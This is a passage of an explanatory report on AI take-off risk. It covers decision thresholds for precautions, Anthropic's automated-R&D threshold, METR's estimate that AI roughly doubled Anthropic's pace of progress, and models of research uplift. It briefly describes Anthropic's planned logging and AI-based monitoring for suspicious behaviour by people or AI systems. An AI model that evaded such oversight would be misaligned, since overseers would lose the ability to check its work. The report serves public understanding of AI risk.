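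That is partly right, because people at AI companies have better information than outsiders, and their warnings were evidence all along. But their money and reputations depend on fast progress, so outsiders could reasonably discount those warnings and then revise their own estimates a lot when an independent evaluator looked at the data. A big revision doesn't prove that the earlier credence was unreasonable.

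### What to believe and what to do

Someone can fail to meet the burden of proof for believing that an event will happen and still easily justify acting to guard against it. People who buy fire insurance, for example, don't think their house will burn down, and it would make no sense for an insurer to require them to prove that it would.

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, but it would still be irresponsible for the mayor to plan as though it certainly will.

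How likely does an event have to be before a precaution is worth taking? Suppose the precaution costs C, and that it would avert a loss of L if the event happened. If the event has probability p, doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. The precaution is worth its cost if C is less than p × L, which means that p has to be higher than

p* = C ÷ L.

If a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 50, the threshold probability for taking it is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. Someone who acts at exactly 2% should expect 49 out of 50 such precautions to be unnecessary. This is consistent with good judgement, because the 50 precautions cost 50 in total and the one that is needed saves 50. A precaution that works only half the time averts half as much on average, so its threshold is 4%.

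How probable a fast take-off must be to justify a precaution depends on what the precaution costs and how much loss it would avert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emergency plan costs 1 and would avert a loss of 1,000, while a long halt to AI development costs 100 and would avert a loss of 500. The plan is worth having if the probability of a take-off is above 0.1%, but the halt is worth it only above 20%. A government that puts the probability at 5% should therefore write the plan and let the research continue. If it used a single threshold for both decisions, it would get one of them wrong.

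Whether a fast take-off counts as "ruled out" should therefore also depend on the precaution being considered. A credence below 1% is low enough to skip the precaution with the 2% threshold, but not the emergency plan.

### Tiny chances and false alarms

If the loss L is large enough, the formula seems to justify anything. With a loss of a billion and a cost of 1, the threshold is a probability of one in a billion, and very few disaster stories are so implausible that you can confidently put them below it. Anybody could then demand your money by describing a big enough catastrophe.

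Some people respond by ignoring all probabilities below some threshold, which is arbitrary but is how most of us live. A better response, where it applies, is that precautions can cause disasters as well as prevent them. Anthropic's argument about a lone developer pausing is an example. If a pause might give the lead to someone reckless, catastrophe is possible with or without the pause. The size of the catastrophe then mostly cancels out, and the decision depends on whether pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises it.

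The objection is strong against someone who argues only that a take-off can't be ruled out. It is much weaker against someone who has reasons for a credence of 5% or 10%, because at those levels ordinary losses are enough to justify a precaution.

False alarms are the more practical worry. They cost money, and they also cost credibility, which the simple formula leaves out. Suppose a public warning costs C to prepare and damages the reputation of whoever gave it by K if nothing happens. The threshold is then

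p* = (C + K) ÷ (L + K).

With C = 1, K = 4 and L = 50, the credence needed to justify acting rises from 2% for a quiet precaution to about 9% for one that involves a public warning. A forecaster with a credence of 5% should therefore take the precaution quietly, if possible, and hold off on the public warning.

Ord expects some of this damage in 2027. Many people heard of the *AI 2027* scenario, and news outlets often reported it as a firm prediction, so he thinks people will treat an uneventful 2027 as a refutation and dismiss everyone associated with the scenario. But the damage depends partly on wording. A forecaster who gave the milestone a 15% chance that year loses no credibility if it doesn't happen, provided people remember the 15%.

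### A threshold for doubling the pace of progress

Companies don't publish a p*. Anthropic instead names conditions that call for extra precautions once they hold, which are easier to check. The relevant capability in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is automated research and development, which for now covers only research on AI. Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two situations.

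One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). That is close to fully automating AI research.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of progress. For this, all of the following have to be true:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
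- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, the year's improvement would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Researchers could get twice as much done and still fall far short of this, because their work is only one of the inputs to progress.

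The threshold's wording puts most of the burden of proof on anyone who claims it has not been met. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that AI caused the doubling, not prove it, and a forecast counts as much as a measurement. This makes sense for an early warning, because a company that waited for proof would take its precautions after the acceleration it was worried about.

### METR's reviews

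METR, a nonprofit, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

Much of the trouble was with a staff survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and it had found in earlier research that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The most important criticism for the question of take-off was that the structure of the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

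METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that the model couldn't automate research in a key field, and there were no public reports of it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. An updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make and still found the support inadequate. The burden in argument needs separate treatment because, as in this case, a developer can fail to establish a claim that its reviewer believes on other grounds.

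By the autumn the disagreement was much narrower. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

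In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. "Plausible" is the right word, since Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by that date.

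Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the fuller study that accompanied the review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic may have met its burden of proof with METR, but not with the public, who have to decide how far to trust METR.

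### Met by expectation

Anthropic made its next statement in a document for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe the risks of its business to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

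Four days later, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

Anthropic said in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and, as Zinner quotes it, "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written in the safety documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the safety documentation is about a single model, while the filing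 is about where the company's research is heading.

Expectations deserve some weight because benchmark scores for a finished model reflect research that the company did months earlier, so a doubling in the pace of research shows up late. But a forecast is harder to audit than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it could not discuss. A company selling shares also has mixed motives, since rapid progress attracts investors and an undisclosed risk may bring lawsuits. It's hard to say how these motives affect its forecasts on balance.

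Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this level include ambitious security research, tests of whether its models have dangerous tendencies, and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. If a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and leaves out important information, Anthropic must also send the report to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company.

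So in the clearest real case, the builder accepted a burden of proof, set the standard and announced that the warning level had been reached, without anyone proving that an explosion was coming. A doubled pace of progress is still far short of a fast take-off. Anyone deciding whether a take-off by 2028 deserves precautions can use the announcement as evidence when estimating its probability, then compare that estimate with p*.

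### How much should people hedge?

Everyone in the dispute can accept that arithmetic and still disagree about how much effort to put into preparing for early dates. Hedging here means preparing for an early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would warrant, because the world will be least ready then.

Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society do far too little to hedge against advanced AI arriving early. He thinks people who work full-time on its risks already hedge strongly and may have gone further, betting on an early date. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what they all work on.

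Ord's argument is about work that takes years to produce results, such as founding an organisation, training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value even if an early arrival made it worthless. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after they allow for the chance of running out of time. He admits that work done now may also be worth more because fewer people are doing it.

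In a detailed reply beneath the essay, one commenter accepts many of Ord's points but still recommends that most people focus on short timelines. They give a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They also think work achieves more if this happens early, because fewer people are working on the problem, it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's, and an early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. They expect work aimed at early dates to remain mostly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates helps less if AI comes early.

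A rough calculation shows how much of this depends on numbers. Let R be how much more a year of work achieves when it is aimed at an early arrival and AI comes early than when it is aimed at a late arrival and AI comes late. Assume at first that work aimed at the wrong date is worthless.

| Chance of an early arrival | R needed to favour short-timeline work | R needed if short-timeline work is worth half as much as late-aimed work when AI comes late |
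| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (Ord's five-year figure) | More than 4 | More than 2 |
| 50% (the commenter's) | More than 1 | More than 0.5 |

At 50%, short-timeline work is the better choice if it achieves even slightly more per year than the alternative. At 20%, it has to achieve two to four times as much, which is possible but needs an argument. The two forecasts also concern different milestones. The commenter is forecasting the full automation of AI research, which would probably come before the civilisation-wide changes Ord has in mind, so their disagreement about dates is smaller than it appears from the figures.

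Another commenter agrees with Ord about broad timelines but doubts that specialists are hedging well. In the commenter's view, many of them study problems that will take a long time to solve, without asking who would solve those problems if AI arrived soon, and too few work on slowing AI down. If that is right, how much work specialists do matters less than what they work on. Someone who sees a 20% chance of AI arriving early could reasonably spend most of their career on slower projects and still want somebody else to have an emergency plan ready by 2028.

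## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The first step towards a fast take-off is for AI to take over AI research. The best public evidence of how far this has gone comes from a small METR team that studied research at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

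This is an estimate of the pace of progress, meaning how fast the models get better. It differs from labour uplift, which is how much more work researchers get done with AI's help. The pace rises by less than the uplift, so if the pace has doubled, researchers are working much more than twice as fast.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI usage, which it used mostly to analyse the data. The article also notes that the team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

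| Quantity | METR's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Pace of progress on well-specified tasks, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Slope of Anthropic's capabilities index (AECI) since October 2025, relative to its earlier slope | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same slope ratio under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
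| The same slope ratio with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, a subjective guess |

A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. News reports tended to drop the qualification "well-specified". For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work, which includes deciding which experiment to run next.

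### Measuring a change in slope

The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The slope is the number of points gained per year.

A slope is hard to measure from a few models. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 20 June 2024 with a score of 130.0, an updated version followed on 22 October with 134.3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 135.8 on 5 February 2025. The slope is about 9 points a year over the whole period, but nearly 13 from June to October and about 5 from October to February. Epoch's uncertainty range for the October model is wider than the entire 5.8-point rise.

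With more models, an analyst can fit a line that bends at a chosen date T:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time, b is the slope before T, and c is the extra slope afterwards. The acceleration is the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, (b + c) ÷ b. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the later slope on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, so an acceleration of 1.9 means the earlier slope was about 15 points a year.

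The choice of T matters a lot when one model is unusually good. Suppose a company finishes a model every quarter, and their scores are 100, 103, 106, 109, 112, 115, 118, 129, 132 and 135. Each model scores 3 points higher than the one before, except the eighth, which scores 11 points higher, perhaps because the company built a bigger model that quarter.

| How the analyst fits the later scores | Later slope ÷ earlier slope |
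| --- | --- |
| Line bends at the sixth model (115) | 1.8 |
| Line bends at the seventh model (118) | 2.1 |
| Same slope throughout, with a one-off jump after the seventh model | 1.0 |

All three rows use the same scores. Scores from more models would help distinguish between the explanations. For example, if the next two models gained 3 points each, the first ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.6, and the jump would look like the better explanation.

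Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, was far better than its predecessors. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that this was a single jump with no lasting change in pace. That argument is hard to defend given Anthropic's unreleased models, which continued on the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

A jump and a steeper slope can also both be real. When dprkay refitted the graph with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new slope began ten weeks after an early version of the model. From these rough fits, made with an AI's help, dprkay guessed that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

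METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the scale, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects how precisely the benchmark data can determine the estimate. One assumption is how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest questions are further apart in difficulty than assumed, the index understates the improvement of a model that starts solving them. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

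Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 makes its later progress look faster. If its normal pace was really 20 points a year, the later pace of 29 would be an acceleration of only 1.45 times. METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4 times, when it includes all developers' models, which may reflect this. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

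Benchmarks, including the ones Anthropic uses, are also running out of hard questions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### The last time progress sped up

AI progress has accelerated before, without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, METR's "time horizon" (the length of task that models can complete), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

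Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the scores of models released over the following six months. It then added another data point and repeated the test. Testing against later models guards against choosing a curve only because it is flexible enough to fit the scores already known.

Progress on three of the four measures had sped up. Two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, or because there was too little early data to detect one. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so companies can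 train models by trial and error.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), uses this history to argue against the claim that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration. The industry's 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no similar speed-up until late 2025, so each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. If AI agents had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning models, the leading edge should now be moving at four times its original pace, but it isn't. Anthropic may instead have gotten the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

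This alternative is serious, and METR accepts part of it. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. It is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. But a better training method could sustain faster progress for a long time, as it seems to have done at OpenAI, so a lasting acceleration doesn't by itself point to AI assistance. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI's progress should accelerate a second time, since its researchers also rely heavily on AI agents.

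### What nobody outside can check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that might settle how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among what METR saw but couldn't describe.

Readers can therefore examine the AECI graph but not METR's main reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favours an explanation other than AI, but it is redacted, as dprkay points out. Two of the eleven quoted researchers mention hiring, and one considers it the biggest factor.

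The missing evidence is mixed. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much.

METR also disclosed two reasons for caution about the process, though neither suggests that the estimate is wrong. A planned check would have covered how Anthropic divided its chips between safety and capabilities work, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

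### Why uplift has to be larger than the gain in pace

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if everyone at an AI company could do everything four times as fast, including meetings, coding and thinking, AI progress would go only about 1.75 times as fast.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them more chips. Redwood Research models this as

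research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where each input is a multiple of its starting level. With four times the labour and the same compute, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast.

Progress also comes from training models on more chips, which faster researchers don't speed up. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, so the overall pace is

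2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 × 1 = 1.77,

or roughly 1.75. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of about 5.3.

Redwood Research is unsure of the exponents and considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. They give very different answers.

| Exponent on labour | Pace with a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
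| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |

In spring 2026, Anthropic was much more pessimistic about how much uplift could speed up progress. It reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. In this model, that implies an exponent of about 0.25, which is below the low end of Redwood Research's range. If METR is right that the pace had doubled by October and that AI was the main reason, Anthropic probably greatly overestimated the uplift needed.

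The formula can also be used to infer the uplift from the pace of progress. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level, which requires an uplift of about 4.2. If the pace is instead 1.3 or 3 times its old level, and all of the increase comes from AI, the uplift is about 2 or about 12, respectively. Modest differences in estimates of the pace therefore imply large differences in how much faster people are working.

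Cotra reaches a higher figure for the present. She starts from a similar calculation, in which doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, the uplift must be the square of that, or four to nine times. But faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at roughly the old rate, so help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift may need to be about tenfold, though she calls the number very uncertain. Redwood Research's formula deliberately leaves this effect out.

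### Eight times as much code

Uplift can also be estimated from Anthropic's code output instead of benchmark scores. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, estimates the research speedup this increase would imply.

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the simplest economic model gives an uplift of

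8^0.5 = 2.8.

That model assumes researchers still spend half their time coding, but they might not, so Kwa tried others. If code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers would shift their time to those tasks and spend only 17% of it coding. They would then have to write code 23 times as fast as before to produce eight times as much, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code can instead replace most other research work, they would spend 95% of their time coding, about 4.2 times as fast as before, and the uplift would be 3.07. The two results are close because people spend more time on code when it is more useful, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same output. By coincidence, these effects offset each other especially well near an eightfold increase in output.

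The estimate also assumes, less plausibly, that every line is as valuable as it used to be. AI may help most with code that matters least, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, described below, the code that developers added was somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 would make Anthropic's real increase about 4.4 times and the uplift around 2.

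People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. If half of the 4.4-fold output were worth almost nothing, the simplest model would give an uplift of only 1.5. Kwa thinks effects this large are unlikely and estimates an uplift of about 2.5, but says others at METR disagree.

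An uplift of 2.5 gives an overall pace of about 1.4 in Redwood Research's formula. That figure was for the spring, so it is compatible with a doubled pace in October if uplift rose quickly in between. Anthropic's code output rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

### Do people know how much faster they are?

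The highest estimates of the speedup from AI come from asking people. The best reason to distrust them is a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

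That slowdown is an old result, measured with old tools, and the evidence for it was never very strong. METR (2025) explained that it had stronger evidence that developers' beliefs about the effect differed from the measured result, because the confidence interval for the measured effect came close to zero but stayed far from what the developers had believed.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In METR (2026), the ten developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, put the average speed-up at 7% and the largest for any developer at 25%.

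These numbers are probably too low, because some developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they might have to, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR now considers the results an unreliable guide to the true speed-up.

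METR turned instead to a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. This time it asked separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced, meaning what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) reports a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. Even people's own accounts therefore suggest that a good part of the extra speed goes into work that matters less.

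In October, Anthropic staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. This is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, and she finds the match surprisingly good. The match deserves little weight, because the answers came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR itself treated them as very loose evidence.

| Period | Source of the estimate | Labour uplift at Anthropic |
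| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2026 | Redwood Research's low-confidence guess | About 1.55 times |
| March 2026 | Median answer in Anthropic's staff survey | 4 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Kwa's analysis of code output | About 2.5 times |
| October 2026 | Cotra's calculation from the doubled pace | About 10 times |
| October 2026 | Average answer in Anthropic's staff polls | About 12 times |

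The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce 12 to 8, which is still enormous, but there's no reason to expect the error to stay the same size. A bigger problem is that people may be answering a different question. When asked how much faster AI makes them, they might compare today's tasks with and without AI, though they would never have done many of those tasks by hand. Redwood Research defines the speedup as how much faster everybody would have to work, at everything, to make up for losing AI, and that number could be far below 12.

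### What the companies' usage data add

Companies can measure AI use more easily than the speed-up it produces. dprkay estimates from a graph OpenAI published about its own research that AI use per researcher roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth a day, or nearly $1.9 million over a year of 250 working days. If those are customer prices and the true cost is a tenth as much, as dprkay supposes, the annual cost is closer to $190,000.

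Researchers who use this much AI presumably find it useful, but their spending doesn't measure how useful it is. Spending also can't double every five weeks for long. Dprkay expects only a few more doublings before the cost becomes unsustainable, although cheaper models or less wasteful use could delay that.

Anthropic tracks how much of its research Claude leads, and Mowshowitz quotes one extrapolation in which Claude leads most of it by mid-2027. That share is hard to convert into speed. If AI does 90% of the work, research could go many times faster if people hardly need to check it, but may go only slightly faster if they still spend most of their day directing and checking it.

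According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas. But experiments that are quick to code may still have to wait for chips, and even ten of them may produce nothing useful.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. The acceleration METR measured came mainly from AI helping people. In October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

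## Are further breakthroughs needed before AI can do AI research alone?

In September 2026, OpenAI reached a goal it had announced the previous autumn, which was to build an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), people at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

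Much of what AI can't yet do is therefore a matter of judgement, including research taste. Companies may be able to automate judgement by training larger versions of today's models on more kinds of task. But it may require a new idea, in which case the date when AI can do research alone depends on when someone has that idea.

### Mathematics as a preview

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks AI will soon progress as quickly in AI research as it has in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2025. Early in 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. By the autumn, AI had taken 88 hours to solve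 one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

Patel accepts that AI has done best where somebody can check the answer, for example in finding counterexamples, and has done much less to create new theories. But he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand, so a long list of settled conjectures is useful to them mostly when it leads to new concepts. AI companies want training recipes that produce smarter models or use fewer chips, and they can use a recipe without knowing why it works. Trying thousands of variations might therefore be a very good way to improve a model, even though it is a poor way to do mathematics.

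His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already seen that a mechanism called attention could let more of the training run in parallel and carry information across long texts. Patel summarises an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a tireless system that combines ideas from neighbouring fields might have found it sooner. This is easier to believe in hindsight, because the example starts from the combination that worked, when in 2015 there were a great many ideas to combine.

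Toby Ord is less impressed by proofs. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), he points out that machines have been taking over mathematical work for more than a century. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers took over completely. Software later took over most of the routine work of rearranging formulas. Ord considers proof the next layer, and he places asking the right questions and inventing new fields above it as more important layers.

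The unit distance problem shows the difference between solving a problem and thinking of one. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the answer is only slightly more than n. In May 2026, an OpenAI model showed that there can be far more. Kucharski reports in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* that the mathematician Tim Gowers would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a person had written it. But the question came from Erdős. Ord calculates that the stars would burn out before a machine working through all possible statements reached this one, even if it could prove any true statement in a microsecond.

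Founding a new field is rarer still. Ord notes that Euclid could have understood the key ideas of higher-dimensional and curved geometry in an afternoon of drawing in the sand, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. He finds very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this kind of work, partly because nobody has a good benchmark for it. He adds that AI may learn to do it "very swiftly".

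Patel replies that Ord's observation can support the opposite conclusion, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions. This is a good reply for AI research, where the main question, whether a given change makes the model better, is already known. But Ord's warning about numbers still applies, because there are far too many possible changes to try them all.

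### Can persistence replace research taste?

Trying an idea takes much more computing power in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing a training recipe uses scarce chips.

Suppose a company has enough chips for 200 experiments a month, and 1% of plausible ideas work. An AI that picks ideas at random will find two good ones a month, whether its list has a thousand ideas or a million. A researcher whose choices work 5% of the time will find ten, so the AI would need five times as many chips to match that researcher.

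AI can therefore substitute persistence for taste only where experiments take little compute. Many do, since researchers try most ideas on small models first. But researchers can see the effect of some choices only in a full-sized training run, and a company can do few of those in a year.

Taste may also be easier to teach in AI research than in mathematics. Ord doubts that AI has learned to ask good mathematical questions, because there is no clear reward to train it on. An AI company, however, has records of thousands of past experiments and their results, and could reward a model for correctly predicting which ones worked. This would teach the model to choose well among familiar kinds of experiment, though perhaps not to recognise a good idea unlike any in the records.

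### METR's tests of judgement

METR tested public models on both checkable work and judgement, and Kinniment and colleagues published the results in an update on 20 November 2026. METR's best-known measure is a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. The January version of the measure used 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or longer. The November version adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

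Models kept improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra expected models to handle tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

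The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research. METR staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that models are still improving at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being good enough for its staff to use. If today's training methods couldn't produce judgement at all, one would not expect this much improvement in a year. But METR has too few such tasks to establish a trend.

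### Why progress is getting harder to measure

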